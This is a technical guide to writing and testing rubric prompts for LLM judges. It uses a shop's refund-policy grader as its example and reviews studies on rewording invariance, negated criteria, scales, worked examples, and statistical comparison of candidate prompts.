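The list helps with edits that look harmless. Shortening "every part of the policy that the customer's question depends on" to "the main points of the policy" makes the sentence read better, but the rule now covers different content and allows small omissions.

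People can still disagree about whether a rewrite is equivalent. One of the paper's examples of an equivalent rewrite turns "must not share private information without verified authorization" into "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". A lawyer might object that a court can authorise a disclosure the customer never consented to.

Changing what a rubric requires can matter far more than changing how it reads. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a judge model grade 72 reports on security problems in invented cloud systems. Of these, 24 were correct and 48 had a planted flaw. A report passed only if it satisfied every check in the rubric. With six hand-written checks, the judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports when the checks were in a list and 97.9% when they were in a single paragraph. With twelve checks written by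 a model, it passed 4.2% in both formats. Nearly all the model-written checks that correct reports failed required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Switching between three Claude models as the judge changed these pass rates by only a few percentage points.

Formatting can also change the standard a judge applies. Asgari and colleagues also had a judge apply ten general checks to answers that people had marked as faithful to their sources. The judge passed 41% of these answers when the checks were written as a list and 75% when they were written as a paragraph. With the list, a single "no" fails an answer, whereas a judge that weighs the paragraph as a whole can still pass an answer with one borderline inference. A team that merges its checks into a paragraph to save space may relax its standard by accident.

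Some rewordings keep the meaning but break a convention. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and converted the ratings back afterwards. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 34 of the 35 combinations, agreement between the two directions was lower than agreement between repeats of the normal scale, and in 30 the gap was more than two percentage points. On one set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating 97.7% of the time on repeats but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. People would probably make occasional mistakes too, since 5 is usually the best mark, but the rubric clearly defined each number.

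### Testing in both directions

A judge that applies its rubric should keep its verdicts when only the rubric's wording changes, and change them in the right direction when the standard changes. Weng and colleagues test for both. Either test alone can miss a faulty judge. A judge that passes every reply does perfectly on the first test but fails the second, because it still passes every reply under a stricter rubric. Another judge could follow every change of standard and still reverse its verdicts when someone moves a clause. Chen and colleagues paired harmless and meaningful edits in the same way, but they edited the claims being judged rather than the rubric.

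The shop can run part of the second half without human labels. Any reply that meets the stricter rule in the table also meets the shop's own rule, and any reply that meets the shop's rule also meets the more lenient one. If the judge passes a reply under the stricter rule but fails it under the shop's own, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. Run-to-run noise will produce a few such cases, but more than a few suggest the judge isn't following the rubric.

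Even when verdicts flip in the right direction, too many or too few of them may flip. In the audit, people failed 40 of the 200 replies. Suppose 25 of those only left something out and the other 15 contradicted the policy. Under the more lenient rule, people would pass the 25, raising the human pass rate from 80% to 92.5%. A judge whose pass rate rose from 84% to 99% would also have moved in the right direction, but it would now pass most of the replies that contradict the policy. Checking the size of the change requires human verdicts under both rules, at least on the replies where the judge's verdict changed.

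### The policy-invariance study

Weng and colleagues ran the two-sided test on judges that decide whether an AI agent has behaved safely. Each judge reads a record of the agent's actions and a written policy listing six kinds of unsafe behaviour, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". The records came from two public collections with human labels, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. The main judges were four small, inexpensive models. One judged all 500 records, and the others judged 200 to 300 each.

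A language model that was not among the judges rewrote the policy in five ways. Three were meant to preserve its meaning, by restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. The other two were meant to change it slightly, by softening "must not" to "should avoid" or by describing safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Three annotators then compared the rewrites with the original on the six properties, and a rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every property preserved. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. Annotators also found no change in 30% of the rewrites meant to alter the policy, so intention alone does not reliably separate the two kinds.

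To correct for noise, the researchers sent each original prompt three times at temperature zero and subtracted the rate of disagreement between runs from the flip rate, much as JudgeSense does. The result is the excess flip rate. In a separate test on 200 ASSEBench records per judge, they switched from a strict version of the policy to a lenient one.

| Judge | Flips on identical reruns | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient | Share of flips that were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites |
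|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

Moving the exceptions produced the highest excess of any equivalent rewrite for three of the four small judges, up to 9.1% for DeepSeek (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 14.6%). The paper gives 9.1% as its maximum, although its results also include an excess of 10.4% for Gemini when sentences were restructured. The 10.4% figure looks less dependable because, when the researchers later collected new data, Gemini's excess for restructured sentences was about 2%, while DeepSeek's for moved exceptions was still above 9%.

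The judges clearly responded to the policy. Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the small judges' verdicts, and 397 of the 398 changes were from unsafe to safe. However, the two versions were far apart, with the strict one telling the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt and the lenient one telling it to lean towards "safe".

The judges may have overreacted. ASSEBench gives each record two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. The two labels matched on 150 of the 200 records in this test, yet the small judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of those 150. Some of these changes may not be mistakes, because Weng and colleagues wrote their own pair of policies, which may be further apart than the labellers' two standards. Still, the result supports only the claim that the judges' verdicts shifted in the right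 direction, not that they shifted by the right amount.

The paper's main conclusion, that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and can't tell them apart, seems too strong. For the three judges with a significant excess, switching to the lenient policy changed five to eight times as many verdicts as moving the exceptions did. The conclusion fits small changes to the standard better. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" gave Haiku an excess of 4.9%, less than the 6.4% from moving the exceptions.

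The study also tested whether flips fall on cases where people would hesitate. It counted a record as clear if its strict and lenient human labels agreed. Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' flips under the five rewrites were on clear records with an equivalent policy. These shares include flips that noise would have caused anyway. After subtracting noise and leaving out Gemini's unreadable outputs, the excess on clear records was still 2.7% to 6.5%. A flip on a clear record can also correct a mistake. In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request and the judge rated this unsafe on every run, but it switched to the correct verdict, "safe", when an irrelevant exception was moved to the front.

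GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, did much better than the small judges on the two-sided test. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than reruns did, while the lenient policy changed 59% of them, all from unsafe to safe. A result from one model on 200 records doesn't show that all large models are this steady, but a team whose judge is sensitive to phrasing has a reason to try a stronger one.

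### The score and the Judge Card

Weng and colleagues combine their measurements into a Policy Invariance Score:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4Δ + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U))

Δ is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, counted as zero if negative. R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go the expected way, and U is the share of flips under equivalent rewrites that were on clear cases. A score of 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini scores 0.70, Sol 0.54, Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini often returned unreadable output, so its score lies between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on whether those outputs count as flips.

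Sol's score under this formula is harsh. Sol's Δ is zero and its R is 1, so the whole deduction comes from U: 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.54, which the researchers label "Fragile". But U isn't corrected for noise, and since Sol flipped no more under equivalent rewrites than on reruns, noise could explain most of its flips on clear cases. U is also a proportion, so it doesn't reflect the number of flips. A judge that flipped only once across all the rewrites would score 0 if that flip was on a clear case with an equivalent policy.

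The researchers acknowledge that the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reflect their own view of how much each fault matters, and that they haven't checked them against the consequences of errors in use. They publish the components so that others can apply different weights. They also chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. Without it, the best and worst scores would be 0.94 and 0.81 instead of 0.70 and 0.03.

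The Judge Card, a standard form for reporting these results, is more useful than the score. It records the model version and date, the policy, the temperature and answer format, the number of reruns, and the noise rate. It also gives the flip rates for each kind of rewrite, the direction of flips when the standard changes, and the number of unreadable outputs. The card shows that Sol's low score has nothing to do with sensitivity to phrasing.

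A card applies only to the policy it was made with. When the researchers repeated the test with a second safety policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the lowest excess of the four small judges (1.1%) to the highest (6.1%), while Haiku's excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. So the shop can't choose a judge for its refund replies using a card made with someone else's policy.

### Asking whether a property holds or fails to hold

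A yes-or-no question is equivalent to its negation with the answers swapped. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put both forms to 14 judges, asking, for instance, whether an answer was truthful and, separately, whether it was not truthful. Other pairs concerned toxic language, grammar, and whether a response gave real help towards a prohibited goal.

Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". The average share of pairs in which a judge gave the same answer twice ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5 mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is worse than the 50% expected from coin tosses. The high figures all came from small models. The four OpenAI models and the four open models with at least 32 billion parameters were all between 5.7% and 8.2%. Noise explains little of GPT-5 mini's figure, because its verdicts disagreed only 0.8% of the time across three identical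 runs. The researchers didn't repeat that check for the other judges.

Some of the judges' explanations also contradict each other. For example, GPT-5 judged a response describing a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. It answered "yes" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing specific design elements, and also "yes" when asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, citing a lack of detail.

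Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for a tendency to agree with whatever is asked. A consistent judge would say "yes" to exactly half of these questions, so Hwang and colleagues measured how far each judge departed from 50%. The Llama models leaned towards "yes" by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and the OpenAI models leaned towards "no" by 0.6 to 1.4. The two forms of the question would produce scores that differ by twice the lean. If the shop's judge had the same lean as GPT-5, asking whether replies are correct would give a pass rate 2.8 points lower than asking whether they are incorrect. For Qwen 2.5 3B, which leaned towards "no" by 18.2 points, the difference would be 36 points. A judge with a small lean can still be inconsistent. Llama 3.2 1B leaned by only 0.2 points because it answered "yes" to both forms of a question about as often as it answered "no" to both.

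Negative criteria can also make it unclear what "true" means. If the criterion is "misstates the refund policy", a judge might answer "true" because the reply has the fault or "false" because the reply is bad. The grader instructions in *RubricHub* (2026) address this with worked examples. In one, the assistant correctly tells a user that smoking is harmful, and the criterion is that the response fails to give accurate information. The judge has to return "false" because the fault is absent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes the same rule in its grading template for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians.

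### Negated and conditional clauses

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested negation inside the rubric, which is closer to the shop's situation. They wrote each of 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in four ways. An affirmative item might require the counsellor to ask about the client's situation before giving advice. The negated version says the counsellor does not give advice without asking first. A third version begins with a condition ("If the client has not asked for advice ..."), and a fourth states the requirement first and adds the same condition as an exception at the end. The first two versions should always receive the same verdict, and so should the last two.

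Six inexpensive models judged Korean conversations using every rubric item in both Korean and English. With English rubrics, a model gave different verdicts to the affirmative and negated versions of an item 12.1% of the time, and to the conditional and exception versions 11.0% of the time. With Korean rubrics, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. If the paired items are equivalent, one verdict must be wrong whenever the two differ, so a 12% flip rate means at least 6% of the verdicts were wrong. Han and Kim needed no human labels to establish this, but they didn't subtract run-to-run noise.

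Different models also disagreed with each other more about negated, conditional and exception items, where the odds that two judges disagreed were 5.6 times as high as for affirmative items. Negation was especially difficult in Korean. On short conversations built to test the exceptions, average kappa between judges from different companies was 0.83 for affirmative items and 0.51 for negated ones in Korean, compared with 0.89 and 0.78 in English.

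A judge can understand the conversation and still return the wrong verdict. In one case, the Korean item said that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised it, but returned "violated". Someone who read only the reason, without comparing it with the verdict, would miss the mistake.

The negated items in this study are double negatives, which people also find hard, so ordinary prohibitions may cause less trouble. Claude wrote all the items, and no person reviewed them before the test. The problem may be largely gone in stronger models. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran for reference with some reasoning enabled, never changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated English items in the short conversations, and changed it in 3.5% of cases in Korean.

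### Reversed rubrics that leave verdicts unchanged

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge changes its verdict when a criterion is reversed. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had a third model rewrite one criterion per conversation to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

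Some of these unchanged verdicts could be correct, even though they suggest that the judge ignores its rubric. In most of them, the verdict was that the response violated both the original criterion and its reverse, which happened in 82.4% of cases for Gemma's answers. Suppose the shop's criterion is "states the 30-day limit" and someone reverses it to "states a limit other than 30 days". A reply that mentions no limit fails both. Only the exact negation, "does not state the 30-day limit", guarantees that the verdict should change. The researchers checked by hand that the rewritten criteria had opposite meanings, but a response can still fail two criteria with opposite meanings.

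A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the criterion fixed. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B judged both correctly in 37.7% of cases, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and reversed the verdicts in 17.8%. Some of the responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but this is still a very poor result. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so its results are weak evidence about current models, but they illustrate the kind of failure that the second half of the two-sided test can uncover.

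Bagaria and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did clearly better than chance. Criteria containing words such as "not" and "fail" tended to go with failing verdicts. This may partly be because criteria phrased that way are harder to meet, so the correlation is weaker evidence against negative wording than the paired tests are.

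### Wording and testing the refund rubric

The shop's rubric says when a reply passes and then says when it fails, which gives the judge two versions of the same rule to reconcile. An affirmative version needs only one:

```
A reply passes if everything it says about refunds agrees with the
policy and it includes every part of the policy that the customer's
question depends on. Every other reply fails.
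```

The answer format should stay as PASS or FAIL, because the meaning of "yes" depends on how the question is worded. The prompt also should not mention what the verdict will mean for the graded model. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that mentioning such consequences generally made three judges more lenient, lowering the share of responses they flagged as unsafe by up to 9.8 percentage points. Version numbers and review notes are best left out as well. When Weng and colleagues added such details to their policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, although some would have changed on a rerun anyway.

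The rule on sale items is an exception, so its position matters. None of these studies shows that one position is more accurate than another. In English, Han and Kim found the same agreement between judges whether the condition came first or last. The shop should keep the rule in one position and test the prompt as a new one if the rule later moves.

To test in both directions, the shop can start by running its current prompt twice to measure noise. Two colleagues who know the policy should then check an equivalent rewording and a version with the sale rule moved to the front against the six properties before the shop runs them. Then it can run the stricter and more lenient rules from the table and count the flips in each direction. Weng and colleagues calculate that detecting an excess of five percentage points over a 5% noise rate takes about 185 items, and detecting three points takes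 477. The shop's 200 replies are therefore enough to find a serious problem with phrasing but could easily miss a moderate one.

The refund policy is part of the judge prompt too. If the program copies it from the shop's website, someone in another department can move the sale rule to the top of the page and change the judge's verdicts without knowing the judge exists. The team should store the policy text with the prompt and rerun the test whenever that text changes.

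## Choosing the parts of a judge prompt

The shop has worded its refund rubric but still has to decide what else goes into the judge prompt. It could grade several criteria at once, use a scale instead of pass or fail, add examples, or drop the one-sentence reason before the verdict. Researchers have tested most of these choices by changing one part of a prompt and comparing the results with human labels. Some findings are fairly consistent, such as the benefit of explaining what the scores mean. Many others differ between judge models, so the research is more useful for choosing which prompts to test than for deciding which is best.

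### One criterion or several

Suppose the shop also wants to know whether replies are polite and whether they answer the customer's question. It could put all three criteria in one judge prompt or make three separate calls. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed each part of an instruction. GPT-4o's results had a rank correlation of 0.464 with human ratings when the questions were asked in separate calls, but only 0.167 when they were all in one call. Llama's correlation fell almost as much. With all the questions in one call, the judges answered "yes" too readily.

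The benefit was smaller for essays. Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of 13 essay criteria, while GPT-4o did better on six and worse on four. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three newer, inexpensive judges both ways on nine sets of human-labelled items. Their main conclusions, about how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers, held in both setups. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the choice matters less for newer models.

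Splitting one broad criterion into parts can also help. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that grading search results on four separate criteria was its most reliable setting, falling behind in only 2 of 12 experiments. But the program then has to combine the answers, and a rule that requires every check to pass can reject many good outputs. If an output must pass ten checks and each wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, only about 60% of good outputs will pass (0.95¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. When Asgari and colleagues went from three general faithfulness checks to ten, the share of faithful answers that passed fell from 77.5% to 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful answers caught rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%.

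More checks do no harm if each one covers a fault that should make the output fail. On the security reports, going from two hand-written checks to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100% without failing any more of the correct ones. The shop should therefore limit its refund criterion to faults that make a reply wrong, and grade politeness in a separate call.

### Pass or fail, or a scale

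In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate how toxic or how positive sentences were, using four scales. They converted all the ratings to a 1–7 scale and compared them with average human ratings. Ratings on the finer scales, 0–1 with decimals and 0–100, were off by an average of 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 for the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. The −3 to 3 scale worked badly for toxicity, which judges overrated by 0.31 points on average. The researchers think the judges probably read zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

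A fine scale suits toxicity, which comes in degrees. But a team that needs a pass or fail then has to choose a cutoff, and judges can differ widely in how much they pass at the same cutoff. When Asgari and colleagues used a general 1–5 scale and passed only reports that scored 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. With yes-or-no checks, the three models had differed by only a few percentage points. In JudgeSense, five-point ratings also changed more with the prompt's wording. The shop has little reason to use a scale, since each reply gives the customer either the right policy or the wrong one.

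### Rubric detail, a reference answer and reasoning

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of a prompt for scoring responses from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained scoring criteria and a reference answer. They sampled five scores for each response and correlated the average with human scores. They measured consistency among the five scores with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

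| Prompt | GPT-4o, reasons first | GPT-4o, score only | Llama 3.1 70B, reasons first | Consistency of GPT-4o, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 | 0.908 |
| Without reference answer | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.581 | 0.921 |
| Without scoring criteria | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.909 |
| Without either | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.346 | 0.896 |

The scoring criteria mattered more than the reference answer, and removing either hurt the weaker judge more than the stronger one. Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. Having the judge reason before scoring made almost no difference with the full prompt, but it recovered some of the loss when the criteria were missing.

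Adding detail to a prompt can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes without changing how many it makes. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges difficult exam questions, a model's answers and the correct answers, and asked whether each answer was right. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and the level of detail barely affected this. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted. With a long prompt containing detailed instructions, examples and a reasoning procedure, that share fell to 52.4%. It fell for nine of the ten models.

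The researchers recommend minimal prompts, which is reasonable when the judge only has to match an answer to a key. In their own toxicity task, however, detailed prompts improved agreement with humans. Their accuracy figures are also probably too high, because most of the "correct" labels came from a vote among the judges themselves. A short rubric also has to cover the right things. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that a shorter rubric about content alone reduced the errors that presentation caused in a safety judge.

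Later results on reasoning mostly agree with Yamauchi and colleagues. Lowering the reasoning effort of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges from medium to low changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), letting Gemma 4 31B think before answering seemed to bring its verdicts closer to the correct ones, but raised the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 1.3% to 9.3%. That experiment had only 32 items. When the prompt includes a clear rubric and the refund policy, asking for a one-sentence reason probably won't make the shop's judge much more accurate, but staff can use the reason to see why the judge failed a reply.

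### Order, score labels and scored references

A rubric usually lists its scores from 1 to 5, in numerals. At the Chinese company Ant Group, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this convention matters. They used five judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of Qwen3 and Mistral Small) and four benchmarks, two of which have human scores. The baseline prompt listed the scores in ascending order and had no reference answer. The researchers then made three kinds of change:

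- They listed the score descriptions in descending or random order.
- They replaced the numerals with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals.
- They added a reference answer that had itself received a score from 1 to 5.

Every judge's scores shifted. Descending order improved the rank correlation with human scores in eight of the ten combinations of judge and benchmark, but the average gain was only 0.009. Random order lowered the correlation in seven combinations. Letters raised it in five, and Roman numerals in four. For Qwen3 8B, the smallest judge, the correlation fell in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 0.043.

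Li and colleagues recommend "intentional yet meaningful deviation from convention", such as descending order or letter grades. This advice seems too strong for such small and inconsistent gains. They ran the judges at temperature zero and reported no repeats, so some of the differences could be noise. Random order gave GPT-4o its best correlation with humans on one benchmark. A team could reasonably include descending order among the prompts it tests, but probably won't gain much from it.

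Scored reference answers had a larger effect. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give responses a similar score. A reference with full marks didn't cause this distortion, and it produced the best or nearly the best agreement with humans. It also corrected DeepSeek-V3's tendency to give more than half of all responses a 5. Part of the advantage may come from the source of the references, since the benchmark supplied the full-mark answers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were prompted to write the weaker ones. Still, a team that includes a single reference should use a fully correct one. The shop's prompt uses the policy itself as the reference, so there is no score for the judge to copy.

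The effect of criterion order is harder to assess. When Huynh and colleagues put four essay criteria in one call, agreement with humans was lowest for the third criterion, language, and higher for the fourth. They suggest that order may have contributed. But agreement was also lowest for language when each criterion had its own call, so the criterion itself probably explains most of the dip.

### Worked examples

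In the same study, adding three scored essays and some context to separate calls significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with humans on all 13 essay criteria. Llama improved on two and got worse on three. On the instruction-following questions, adding examples made no significant difference for either model. The sample essays answered the same assignment as the essays being graded, but the instruction-following examples came from other instructions with other questions.

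Examples can also make a judge more sensitive to the order of the responses. In a pairwise task with Qwen3.6 27B, Feng and colleagues found that prompts with examples made the judge less sensitive to wording than plain paraphrases did, but more sensitive to which response came first. Accuracy also fell by 6.4 points when tied votes counted as undecided, or by 1.9 points when a coin toss settled them.

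The shop's prompt has one example, and its verdict is FAIL. A natural version to test would add a borderline reply that should pass, such as one that omits the sale rule when the customer asks about a full-price kettle. Examples like this have to come from outside the items the shop uses to compare prompts.

### Tone, and permission to answer "cannot tell"

Telling a judge to be harsh lowers its scores, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS 120B rate explanations by four models on nine criteria, then rate them again with three added lines telling it to be a harsh but fair critic. The average score fell in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and criterion and stayed the same in the other three. Most of the drops were below 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The exception was coherence, where GPT-OSS lowered the average for its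 own explanations from 4.86 to 3.63, moving them from third place to last.

Overton considers the harsh scores more useful because they are more spread out. But the test had no human labels, and a judge can spread out its scores by inventing faults. The original prompt already told the judge to be "very critical", so this wasn't a comparison with a neutral tone. If the shop wants a stricter judge, it is better to write down what should fail, because staff can check a reply against a written rule but not against an instruction to be harsh.

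There is little evidence on the effect of a "cannot tell" option. Rao and Callison-Burch allowed their judges to answer that they could not assess a criterion, but they didn't test the same language-model judges without that option. They also left such answers out of the accuracy figures, which is common but can make a judge that avoids hard cases look more accurate than it is.

Whether abstaining pays depends on what it costs. Feng and colleagues give a wrong decision a cost of 1 and an undecided one a cost of c, so that

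loss = P(wrong) + c × P(undecided)

In one of their experiments, lowering a judge's temperature reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points but increased undecided ones by 14.7. By those estimates, the change was worthwhile if c was below 0.87. The undecided cases there came mostly from tied votes, but the same calculation applies to a judge that may answer CANNOT TELL. For the shop, handling such answers takes a few minutes of staff time, which is not much if they are rare. The option makes most sense for replies that depend on something missing from the prompt, such as a photo the customer attached. The shop should report these cases separately and not drop them from the total.

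### Differences between models and settings

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested several components together to see which matter most. They collected 153 psychology essays from three UK universities, with marks from human examiners. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked every essay with 27 prompts, which combined three versions of each of three components:

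- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric for the assignment.
- **Calibration:** none, information about how marks are usually distributed, or that information plus a warning that language models bunch their marks together.
- **Strategy:** giving a mark directly, assessing three qualities before giving one, or choosing a grade band and then a mark within it.

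The researchers calculated each prompt's root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance from the human mark, and then how much of the variation in this error each component explained. The criteria explained 57% for Gemini, and the strategy explained 35% for GPT. For Claude, the strategy explained 32% and calibration 24%. The other components had no significant effect.

These percentages are rough. With 27 prompts per model, the 95% interval for Gemini's 57% runs from 29% to 78%, and the interval for GPT's 35% runs from 8% to 60%. A component that is significant for only one model may still have similar effects on both. The study gives good reason not to assume that one model's best prompt will suit another, but it doesn't establish which component matters most for each.

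At each university, the best combination of model and prompt beat a baseline that gave every essay the average mark, and the worst combination did worse than the baseline. At the first university, the errors were 5.84 marks for the best, 6.95 for the baseline and 10.94 for the worst. The prompt alone doesn't explain the gap between best and worst, which Corsi and colleagues present as the difference between a good and a bad configuration. The best result there came from Gemini and the worst from Claude, and the best and worst results came from different models at the other two universities too. The researchers also chose the best and worst combinations using the same essays on which they report the errors, which exaggerates the gap. They have kept another 611 essays for a later test.

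The best prompt also varied by university. It included the full rubric at two universities and no rubric at the third. There were only about 50 essays from each, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

*A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compares judge prompts written by people with those written by language models. Fifteen information-retrieval researchers and 15 language models each wrote a binary prompt, a graded prompt with scores from 0 to 3, and a pairwise prompt for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Arabzadeh and Clarke removed unusable prompts, which left 12 researchers and 12 models. Three judges then applied the remaining prompts to passages that human assessors had already labelled. The table gives the average agreement with those labels, with the variance between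 prompts in brackets. The first two columns of figures are Cohen's kappa, and the last is the share of pairs that the judge ranked correctly in both orders.

| Judge | Author of the prompts | Graded | Binary | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Models | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.434 (0.003) | 0.849 (0.000) |
| GPT-4o | People | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.270 (0.098) | 0.578 (0.139) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Models | 0.033 (0.002) | 0.303 (0.010) | 0.439 (0.066) |
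| Llama 3.2 3B | People | 0.102 (0.003) | 0.167 (0.041) | 0.330 (0.073) |
| Mistral 7B | Models | 0.008 (0.004) | 0.405 (0.001) | 0.574 (0.014) |
| Mistral 7B | People | 0.004 (0.005) | 0.243 (0.051) | 0.442 (0.073) |

Model-written prompts did better on average for binary and pairwise judgments. For graded judgments, authorship made little difference except with Llama, which did better with human prompts. But the averages may exaggerate how much worse a typical human prompt is. The variance of 0.139 for GPT-4o is about what would result if a third of the human prompts had failed almost completely and the rest had matched the model-written ones. A few prompts that broke the answer format could have caused this. The human authors also wrote their prompts without testing them, whereas in practice people can test theirs.

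Arabzadeh and Clarke's study doesn't clearly show which judgment format is least sensitive to the prompt. They conclude that graded judgments are the most sensitive and binary and pairwise ones the least, but in their own figures the variance is lowest for graded judgments in four of the six rows. For the two small judges, this is partly because graded agreement was close to zero whatever the prompt. The study does offer some support for breaking a criterion into parts, since UMBRELA, an existing graded prompt that splits relevance into finer aspects, was among the best for all three judges.

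### Comparing candidates on the same items

The shop can now write a handful of candidate prompts, which should all enforce the same refund standard but differ in components where the evidence is inconclusive, such as the examples or the instruction to give a reason before the verdict. The shop then runs each candidate with the same judge model and settings on the same development set, a collection of replies that people have labelled for this purpose.

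Suppose prompt A is the current prompt and prompt B has a more detailed rubric. Here is how their verdicts compare with the human labels on 200 development replies that are not in the audit.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 158 | 18 |
| A wrong | 8 | 16 |

A is right on 176 replies and B on 166, so A leads by five percentage points. The 174 replies on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to separate them. The exact McNemar test uses only the other 26. If the prompts were equally good, each of those replies would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, is

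p = 2 × Σ C(26, k) / 2²⁶, summed over k = 18 to 26, ≈ 0.08

A lead this large would therefore appear about 8% of the time between two equally good prompts. A is probably better, but its true lead could plausibly be between about zero and ten points. With the same proportions on 400 replies, the split would be 36 to 16 and p would be below 0.01. Asgari and colleagues used this test to compare ten checks with a free-form verdict. In one run, 29 faithful answers passed only with the free-form verdict and none passed only with the checks, so the checks were almost certainly stricter.

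The shop should also look at which mistakes each prompt makes. Of the 200 replies, people passed 160 and failed 40.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures (wrong replies passed) | 16 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| False alarms (correct replies failed) | 8 of 160 | 23 of 160 |

B makes more mistakes overall, but it misses fewer wrong replies. If a missed failure is w times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 16w + 8 for A and 11w + 23 for B. The two are equal when w is 3. A false alarm means a short check by a staff member, while a missed failure could leave a customer with a promise the shop won't keep. If the shop thinks a missed failure is more than three times as bad, it should lean towards B.

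The evidence for that choice is still weak. Of the 40 wrong replies, B alone judged seven correctly and A alone judged two correctly, which gives p = 0.18. Of the 160 correct replies, A alone judged 16 correctly and B alone judged one correctly, so B's extra false alarms are almost certainly real. Before switching to B, the shop should label more wrong replies to find out whether B really catches more of them.

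Accuracy alone can be badly misleading when the mix of items is unusual. Asgari and colleagues tested one model-written rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. The rubric would be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of reports were flawed.

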